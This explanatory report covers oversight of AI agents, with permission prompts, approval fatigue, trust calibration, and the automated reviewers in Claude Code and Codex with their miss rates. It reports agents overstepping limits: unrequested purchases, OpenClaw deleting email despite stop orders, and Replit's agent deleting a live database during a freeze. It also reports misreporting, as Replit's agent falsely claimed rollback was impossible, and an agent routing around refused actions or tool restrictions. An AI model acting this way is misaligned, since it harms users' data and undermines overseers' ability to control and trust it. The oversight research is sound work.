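# Designing interfaces for overseeing AI agents, calibrating trust in opaque systems, and personalising AI to individual users

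## What it takes to supervise an AI agent and to trust it to the right degree

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools to take actions, such as running commands, browsing websites or sending messages. An agent can book and pay for a flight on the airline's site, whereas a chatbot that suggests a flight leaves the booking to its user. Agents now write software, sort email, fill in spreadsheets and buy things, often working for long stretches with nobody watching.

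Oversight is the work of noticing, preventing and correcting an agent's mistakes. The people who do it see very little of the agent's work directly. They mostly see an interface, which may include requests for permission, a list of steps, a final summary and a page of settings. Research on how to design that interface draws on decades of work on how people supervise automatic machinery in cockpits and power plants, and when they trust it. Personalisation is a newer concern. An assistant that remembers its user needs fewer instructions, but it may also hold a user model, a picture of that person which they have never seen.

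### One request, from goal to report

Suppose a user gives an agent access to her email and a web browser and asks it to book a flight to a conference in Lisbon, on the dates in the organiser's email, for no more than €300. The agent plans to find the email, read the dates, search for flights, choose one and pay. It then acts one tool at a time, using the result of each step in the next. If it mistakes the date of the welcome dinner for the first day of the conference, every later step will still run normally but rely on the wrong date. At the end, the agent reports that it has booked a flight for €274.

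The user can step in before the agent starts. In the help page for *ChatGPT agent*, an earlier product, OpenAI advised people to enable only the apps a task needs and to avoid open-ended prompts like "Check my email and handle everything." She can also set a standing rule, which allows or forbids a whole class of actions in advance, such as never deleting email. And she can ask to see the plan, where she can easily catch a mistake such as a wrong date. However, *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites evidence that reviewing a plausible plan beforehand can increase misplaced trust.

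While an agent works, the user usually oversees it through permission prompts, which pause the agent until the user allows or refuses an action. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the assistant should ask for confirmation before any action that is hard to undo or commits the user financially or legally, and the user should then check the website, recipient, dates and price. Prompts matter most for overreach, when the agent goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised, often in ways that look helpful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) scripted a simulated day of email and airport travel. The agent needed 11 actions for its assigned tasks and attempted 7 more that nobody had requested, including buying a $12 travel insurance policy and a $25 lounge pass and looking through the user's bank transactions.

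An agent has to ask a person early enough for the answer to matter. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, classes a request made only after an irreversible action as notification rather than control. It adds that, to intervene, a person must also be able to inspect the evidence, pause the work, withdraw the agent's access and return to a safe state.

After the agent books a flight, the user can compare its report with the airline's confirmation. This catches a wrong date, though perhaps too late for a refund. It is less likely to catch a choice that the report leaves out, such as passing over a refundable fare that cost €7 more. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes the general problem that the agent has already made all the underlying decisions by the time the output arrives, and that the account of them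 is often buried in long intermediate text.

People pay more attention at some of these moments than at others. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. The developers configured agents in advance, worked out plans with them and reviewed the results, but rarely watched an agent while it ran. This pattern may not hold everywhere. Twelve of the 17 worked at one large technology company, and the developers were heavy users who tended to hand over small tasks that finished quickly.

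### Why nobody can simply read the agent's reasons

The Lisbon booking is harder to oversee because the user cannot look up why the agent chose that flight. The agent runs on an opaque system, which means that nobody, including its makers, can fully explain its outputs.

At the centre of most agents is a large neural network, which is in effect a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers. Programmers don't choose these numbers; an automatic training process adjusts them over an enormous quantity of examples to improve the network's outputs. When the agent picks a flight, the computer converts the text in front of it (the request, the email, the search results) into numbers, runs them through the calculation and converts the result back into words, a fragment at a time. An engineer with access to the network could print every multiplication, but the printout would be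 useless to the traveller because no line of it corresponds to a reason such as "the later flight avoids a night connection". Whatever serves as that reason is spread across many numbers, each of which is also used for other work. Researchers can identify some of these patterns and test what changes when they alter them, but this gives only a partial account, which a user could not quickly check.

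Asking the agent for its reasons does not solve the problem, because the answer is more output from the same calculation and may not match what produced the choice. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed estimated, without measuring it, that the agent's explanations of its actions were wrong about 10% of the time, and equally confident when wrong. A user can often verify what an agent did, by checking a date or a price, but can much less often verify why.

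### Supervisory control and its ironies

Long before language models, the American engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the idea of supervisory control, in which a person directs a process through a computer that handles the details. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare the supervisor to a manager, who gives general directions that staff turn into detailed actions and who receives summaries in return. The supervisor works in a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better next time. Small adjustments happen constantly during monitoring, while learning feeds back into planning only at long intervals. The supervisor cannot be aware of everything in the system, so a good design must supply only the information each decision needs.

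The cycle still fits AI agents, with some changes. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects and then had them draw diagrams of how they supervised. Planning and instructing had largely merged, since a plan in ordinary language already serves as the instruction. Checking finished work had become a separate stage. The developers also described a waiting stage between instructing and checking, absent from Sheridan's scheme, when they started other agents, did other work or watched YouTube.

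Waiting is sensible if the agent is good, but it recreates a problem in factories and cockpits that the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without practice, so the operator may have become a beginner again when something unusual calls for more skill than normal. The operator also lacks a current sense of the process. People who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire one, but someone just summoned by an alarm has not had that chance. Operators cannot stay ready by paying closer attention either, because even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour.

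Bainbridge observed that companies install computers to make decisions because they decide faster than people and weigh more factors at once. A person therefore cannot confirm in real time that the computer is deciding correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable on the whole. If operators must check the details, Bainbridge argued, the computer has to work by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. An opaque system cannot fully meet that condition even when slowed down, because operators cannot fully follow its methods.

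Not all of this applies to AI agents. A user can often pause an agent for an hour and lose only time, whereas a chemical plant keeps running while its operator thinks. The traveller has probably not forgotten how to book a flight, either. The problem is worse for a programmer who must repair thousands of lines of code that an agent wrote. Bainbridge also recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, but agents frequently leave silent defects, which are faults in finished work that no visible check or error message reveals.

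### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

If close checking is impractical, people fall back on trust. The review *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account, which separates three things people often conflate. Trust is an attitude, the user's expectation that the system will do what she needs when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Trustworthiness is how capable the system really is at the task. Reliance is behaviour, acting on what the system produces. A user's trust can differ from both the system's trustworthiness and her reliance on it. For example, a traveller in a hurry may approve a booking by an agent she half doubts, while another may trust the agent completely but find it quicker to book the flight himself.

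Trust calibration is the match between how far a user trusts a system and how reliable it is. If an agent gets 90 bookings in 100 right, a user who expects nearly all of them to be right trusts it too much, and one who expects half to be right trusts it too little. Overreliance means acting on output that one should have rejected or checked, and underreliance means rejecting output that one should have used. Lee and See give examples of both from older automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. Later experiments formally measure overreliance and underreliance by counting individual decisions.

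One overall level of trust is too crude, however, because an agent may be excellent at reading dates out of emails and poor at understanding refund conditions. Lee and See therefore add specificity, the degree to which a person's trust varies with the function in use and the circumstances at the time. They also sort the information that trust can rest on into performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Information about process is mostly missing for an opaque system. Users have to rely on the track record, the maker's stated intentions and whatever the interface shows of the process, so the design of that part of the interface matters a good deal.

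Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibrating trust presupposes someone who can judge whether the system's output is correct. They imagine a hiker who asks a decision aid for directions as a storm approaches. The tool correctly identifies the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust in the tool's answer was well placed, but that does little to show whether the decision was a good one. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems and object to its use everywhere else. The Lisbon trip involves both kinds of problem. The date and the price have right answers, but "the best flight" may not have one until the traveller works out what she cares about. Experimenters usually need a known right answer to score participants, so their figures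 best describe the well-defined part of an agent's work.

### Automation bias

People often follow a machine they know is fallible, even where right answers exist. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Skitka, distinguishes two resulting errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid failed to report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

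Skitka's first experiment put 80 students through a simplified flight simulation in which they had to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this group that the aid was imperfect and that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave a wrong recommendation, and students followed 3.92 of these on average, although the correct reading was on the screen.

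Students with the aid still did better overall than those without it, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. They underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%, but they still relied on it in most of the cases where it misled them. Asking users how much they trust an agent is therefore a poor substitute for watching what they do. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit on a simplified flying task, which is a reason to be careful with the exact rates.

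### Counting what a check stops

Experiments on agents need a way to score the checks on an agent's actions. A check can be a person answering prompts or automated review, in which a separate AI model allows or blocks actions in the user's place. The two main measures are the catch rate, which is the share of bad actions that the check stops, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good actions that it stops.

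Suppose an agent attempts 200 actions, of which 10 are bad and 190 are good, and a reviewer stops 8 of the bad ones and 19 of the good ones. The catch rate is 8/10, or 80%, and the false-alarm rate is 19/190, or 10%. Yet 19 of the reviewer's 27 stops, about 70%, are needless. When bad actions are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate means that most interruptions waste the user's time.

The catch rate and the false-alarm rate have to be read together, because a check that blocks everything has a perfect catch rate and makes the agent useless. Yan therefore reports the share of overreach that each design blocked alongside the share of required actions that it let through, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate. Yan also tested an AI classifier that sorts an agent's tools by their consequences, and found the usual trade-off between the two rates. Under a simulated rule banning a category of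 action, the classifier stopped 86% of the tools in that category (the catch rate) and 4% of the tools outside it (the false-alarm rate). Sending its uncertain cases to the user cut the share of banned tools that could slip through unreviewed from 14% to 11%, but raised the share of permitted tools that caused an interruption from 4% to 7%.

Those extra interruptions add to approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while automated review caught 89%. Approval fatigue is one likely reason the testers missed so many. The two rates also don't account for severity, so an unwanted lounge pass counts as much as a deleted archive.

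The next ten cases apply these ideas to products, incidents, experiments and a law. They cover which interfaces help people catch an agent's mistakes without overwhelming them with false alarms, and what makes people trust a system more or less than it deserves. The last cases are about what users gain and risk when an assistant also keeps a detailed profile of them.

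## Permission prompts in Claude Code, and the software that replaced them

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A developer describes a job in ordinary language, and the agent reads and edits the project's files and runs commands on the developer's computer until the job is done. Those commands can do almost anything the developer could, including deleting work and sending it to strangers. Until August 2026, the permission prompt was the standard protection against a bad command. New sessions now normally begin in auto mode, Anthropic's name for automated review.

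Anthropic defended the change with usage data and an experiment on more than a thousand people. Both help answer the older question of whether approving actions one by one works as oversight at all.

### How the prompts work, and how people avoid them

In what Anthropic now calls Manual mode, Claude Code reads files inside the project without asking. It shows a permission prompt before most actions that edit a file, run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or reach the network, and the prompt includes a "don't ask again" option. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the alternative, calls the original settings "purposefully conservative" and says that users could not start a large task under them and walk away.

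Permission prompts often show too little for users to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that 31 involved prompts that displayed a command but not its effects. A prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the reports. Some users had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session.

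Claude Code users can avoid the prompts by writing standing rules or by switching to a bypass mode that turns off nearly all the checks. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed shell commands, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were very broad. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which can run any program, including one the agent has just written. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

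*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habits among OpenAI's own staff. A sizeable minority of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, allowed every command that began with "python". One person's settings permanently allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with its safeguards off.

For many users, then, automated review was not competing with a careful human reader. It was competing with no check at all.

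### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reported that users who kept the prompts approved 93% of them, and by August the company's figure was 97%. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of approval fatigue, but a high approval rate isn't enough to establish that. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will also approve 97%, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

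Anthropic's better evidence compares individual permission requests with plans, which Claude Code can propose for approval before it changes anything. Users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests, so they do push back when the product shows them something they are willing to read. But many of the plan rejections must be ordinary editing, which explains some of the gap. Users reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and then tell the agent what to change. The comparison also doesn't measure how many approved commands a careful reader would have refused.

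Developers' descriptions of their own habits broadly fit the fatigue account. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike.

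Their attention varied with the type of request. About 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher system privileges, and 64% at requests they had not expected. This is a sensible way to ration effort if dangerous requests look unusual.

Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers who want software to learn a user's preferences from past clicks. Someone who has approved the same request thirty times may only have been tired or in a hurry. Refusals are ambiguous too, because the user may object to that one command or to the whole approach. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether that route respected the limit.

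In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how carefully they reviewed an agent's code and its permission prompts. They found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents.

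All of this is self-reported by volunteers. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70% also said that they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with what happened when Anthropic showed people a dangerous command.

### Do experienced users supervise in a different way?

More hopefully, people may abandon prompts because they have found a better way to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked for evidence of this in records of Claude Code sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also rose. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping), while experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced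 users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong.

The data are consistent with that, and with less flattering explanations. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that newcomers began with prompts only because prompts were the default at the time. The two trends are also mechanically linked, because users who turn off prompts can no longer redirect the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since most of those the product did not suit will have left.

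The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. In Anthropic's sample, which an AI model classified, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues also stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Interrupting seems to be mainly a way to steer the work. It is poorly suited to stopping a deletion, which can finish before anyone has time to react.

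### Automated review, step by step

The reviewer has to deal with cases like this one from Anthropic's incident log. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project in which developers try out changes). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

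Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the fixed sequence that such a command goes through in auto mode. Claude Code first looks for a standing rule that allows or blocks it. Narrow rules, such as permission to run the project's tests, still apply, but auto mode suspends very broad ones because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the reviewer. Claude Code then allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder, which the user can inspect afterwards. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including the command to delete the branches.

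By default, the reviewer is Claude Sonnet 5. It receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file, the agent's earlier actions except simple lookups, and the action it must decide on. It normally doesn't receive the agent's commentary or tool results. When Anthropic tried including these, the reviewer got worse at spotting overreach. It missed the fewest cases when it saw the actions without the user's messages, but then it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

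If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't check, without the tool results, whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word verdict. If the verdict is "allow", the review ends. If it is "block", the model considers the same material again, reasoning in writing before it decides. Only a small share of actions therefore reach the slow, expensive second stage.

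Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March. Out of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees, the first stage flagged 8.5%. The second stage cleared most of those, leaving 0.4% blocked, but it also cleared some actions it should have stopped. On 52 real cases of overreach, the first stage alone missed 6.6%, and the full system missed 17%, or about nine cases. With a sample that small, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

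In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

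When auto mode refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way rather than work around the block. The user sees a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent refusals. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary permission prompts return. It resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Users can also write a rule that forces a prompt for particular commands.

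The reviewer should also enforce limits that a user states in conversation. If she writes "don't push", it should block any attempt to send code to the server until she lifts the ban. But Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space, which may remove the message containing the ban, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that has to hold.

Auto mode now also nudges the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's request depends on them. The February study had counted such questions as a valuable kind of oversight, and found that Claude Code stopped to ask them more often than people interrupted it.

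### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare the reviewer with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then tested auto mode on the same commands.

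The testers refused 143 of the commands, a catch rate of 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the other figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

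Requiring both the tester and the software to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the software alone. Also asking a person about every action would therefore have caught six more commands, but it would have brought back all the interruptions that auto mode is meant to remove.

The testers also helped least with the commands that auto mode missed. They caught 14.6% of the commands that it blocked, but only 5.2% of the 116 that it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they would probably have caught about 16 of those 116 rather than 6. Apparently the commands that got past the software were also harder for people to recognise.

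The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't explain all of the approvals, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They may not have understood the commands, read them, or cared what happened.

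That last possibility is the main reason to doubt that 13.6% applies to ordinary users. Unlike a developer who sees a command that would erase her own unfinished work, a hired tester in a disposable environment has no reason to stop. The testers may well have thought their job was to keep the task moving.

Anthropic has some evidence from real use that is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. But nobody assigned users to a mode, and people may have kept manual approval for their riskier projects. The sample also excludes unflagged sessions, and an AI model did the grading.

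Anthropic chose the commands in the experiment and sells the product that performed best. Clearly dangerous commands favour a reviewer whose instructions list kinds of dangerous command. An earlier version of the reviewer did worse on the 52 real cases from March, where the danger often came from interpreting a vague request too broadly. Anthropic reported no false-alarm rate for the experiment, which makes the 89% hard to interpret. The company also has commercial reasons to want fewer prompts, because it says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests.

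None of these objections is likely to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, but they do make it unsafe to treat 13.6% as the catch rate of human oversight in general. Anthropic itself still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems customers depend on). This advice makes sense only if a developer examining one important change does much better than a tester on a fiftieth prompt. That is plausible and consistent with the 39% rejection rate for plans, but the experiment did not measure it.

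### Codex and the sandbox

OpenAI released a similar system for Codex in April 2026, but it differs in which actions it reviews. Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where the computer itself prevents the agent from changing files elsewhere or using the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer considers only requests to cross that boundary, so anything the sandbox already permits runs without review.

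Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the proportions depend on the task and on how the user sets up the sandbox.

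The seven refusals indicate how rarely the system blocks the agent, but not how many of the 713 approved actions were bad. OpenAI used artificial test cases to check how well the reviewer catches bad actions, and it caught 90.3% of those involving overreach. The reviewer never sees harmful actions that stay within the sandbox, such as wrecking files in the project folder.

The Codex reviewer also has more information than Anthropic's. It receives the results of the agent's actions and the agent's visible updates, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can run read-only checks. After three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, Codex halts the turn. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry and may refuse it again.

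### When the request leaves the limits unsaid

Both companies wrote their own tests. In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues independently tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a Chinese rival, for their paper *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). They used 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately vague requests, such as one to delete out-of-date files that didn't say whose files the agent could touch. A hidden answer key defined the proper limits. The agents often exceeded those limits, and the reviewers mostly allowed it.

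| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

These rates are far worse than the companies' own, but the reviewers were mostly not to blame. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the limits and submitted the same actions again, Claude Code's reviewer approved 8% of the out-of-scope actions, and the other two approved 20% to 26%. Wrongly blocked actions fell to 3% or less. The agents improved even more than the reviewers, attempting no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the limits stated.

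Some of the remaining errors came from how the Codex reviewer weighs risk. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because it judged that the damage would be small or reversible. A user who had just forbidden the action might not accept that reasoning.

The samples are small, and the added sentences came from the answer key, so they were more complete than a real user's instructions usually are. Even so, the test shows that the user can contribute something a reviewer can't, because she knows which files belong to a colleague. She can say so in one sentence at the start, whereas with a prompt in the middle of the task she has to notice that a particular file name is the wrong one. A later case examines whether people without programming experience can write such limits.

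### Changes since October 2026

On 22 October Anthropic announced that from the following week auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Many people who use those apps don't write software, but the experiment and the usage figures all come from Claude Code. Anthropic published no equivalent results for the other apps with the announcement.

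The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the default on three subscription plans in late August and on every plan by 12 November. Sessions under Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law still start in Manual mode, and so do scripted runs. Because no one is present to approve actions during a scripted run, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged approval in advance.

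Since the spring, Anthropic has added many actions to its list of those the reviewer blocks by default, including merging changes that no human has approved and disabling tests that guard security features. It has also relaxed at least one rule. In March the reviewer blocked agents from sending changes straight to a project's main branch, the version that everyone else builds on. By late November it allowed this by default, and developers who want to be asked first have to write a rule that restores the prompt.

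## The deleted inbox, and the controls for confirming, stopping and undoing

In February 2026 an AI agent deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had told it in a chat message to wait for her approval, and it kept going while she typed orders to stop. The agent apparently had access to her email without permission prompts or automated review.

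### How the agent lost its instruction

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through a messaging app. Yue ran it on a Mac mini, where it had spent weeks sorting a small test inbox. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent was archiving old mail from some accounts when she asked it to look at her real inbox too. Willison (2026) quotes her request: "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to."

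The real inbox was far larger than the test one. Yue concluded that its size had triggered compaction, which removed her instruction to wait but left the agent with the task of tidying the mailbox. Compaction is the same condensing of long conversations that can erase a user's ban in Claude Code.

The screenshot shows commands for moving mail to the trash in bulk. One, annotated "Nuclear option", covers everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the commands continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

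Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central reported that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a conference that Yue lost her entire inbox. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she could probably have recovered much of it.

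The diagnosis is also Yue's own, and she was not sure it was complete. Before the incident she had removed every instruction to be proactive that she could find in the agent's configuration files, but she wrote afterwards that she might have missed something.

Compaction may explain why the deletions began, but it is a poor explanation for why Yue's messages were ignored, since they were the newest text in the conversation. A likelier explanation is that the software passed them to the model as ordinary conversation. The release notes for the version of OpenClaw (2026) numbered for 24 February, the day after Yue's post, suggest this. They don't mention her, but they show that the version added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that the software itself treats as an order to halt.

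When Yue confronted the agent, it apologised and reported that it had saved a "hard rule" in its memory requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting. That rule is another text instruction to the model, much like the one that had just failed.

### Replit's deleted database

Seven months earlier, an agent had deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur trying out Replit, a service that builds and runs software from plain-language descriptions. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that the deletion happened during a freeze on all changes. The agent later acknowledged that it had been told not to proceed without human approval. It wrote that it had panicked at some empty query results, but an opaque system's account of itself is weak evidence of the cause.

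The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he believed it at first, but the rollback worked when he tried it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes, but an undo control is of little use to someone who believes an agent's claim that it doesn't exist.

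Lemkin went back to the service and tried another code freeze, which the agent also broke. He wrote that "there is no way to enforce a code freeze". Repeating an instruction didn't help either. In a video about the agent's other errors, which included filling a database with 4,000 fictional people, he said he had told it eleven times, in capital letters, not to do one particular thing.

### Instructions and limits

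Lemkin's word "enforce" points to the main design distinction in both incidents, between an instruction and a limit. An instruction is text that the model receives along with everything else, and it works only if the model's output complies. A limit is a rule in the software around the model, and it holds whatever the output is. If Yue had given the agent permission to read her mailbox but not to change it, the mail service would have refused every deletion, even after the instruction was lost. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in general terms, between the action a model selects and the permission the system finally exercises.

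*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 38 of them the agent ignored an explicit instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the agent's context, as Yue's apparently did. Better models may ignore fewer instructions, but no model can follow an instruction that is no longer in its context.

Limits also fail if they apply only to particular tools or commands. In 77 of the reports, an agent could get round a restriction on the product's built-in tools by typing a shell command instead. If a product blocks its own delete tool, the agent can still use the command "rm", and if the product blocks that too, the agent can delete the file with a line of Python. The limit has to apply to the file or the mailbox, whichever command the agent uses.

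Replit now has a limit of this kind. According to Replit's *Production databases*, the agent cannot modify the production database, which holds a live app's data. It works on a separate development database and can usually read the live data through a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the data reach the live app only when the user publishes them. Replit first flags any change that could remove data, and the user can test the new version on a temporary copy.

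Publishing can still delete live data. If the agent has renamed a column, Replit asks the user to confirm the rename, and publishing without that confirmation drops the column's data. The limit has reduced the ways of losing live data to a few decisions that the user has to get right at a predictable moment.

Limits also stop agents from doing useful work. A read-only agent can't tidy an inbox, and people who want that done will loosen the limit. One user of Cursor, a coding tool, switched off delete protection so the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Most products therefore let agents take some consequential actions and add controls over those actions.

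### Confirmation, watching and takeover in ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined several of these controls. It used a web browser on a remote computer for tasks such as booking appointments and filling shopping carts. OpenAI has since replaced it with ChatGPT Work, but its test results still show what each control was for.

The most common control was confirmation. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask the user before finalising an action with outside effects, such as making a purchase or sending an email. This lets the user catch both mistakes, such as a wrong recipient, and overreach, such as an unwanted purchase, before the action goes through. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the model asked in 91.0% of the test cases where it should have. OpenAI called this an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many proper confirmations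 as failures. Two versions of Operator, the agent's predecessor, had scored 90.8% and 92.1%.

An agent that made one in eleven payments without confirmation would be unacceptable. OpenAI tested critical actions separately, and the model paused for confirmation before 100.0% of financial transactions, 100.0% of changes to permissions (such as who can open a shared document) and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

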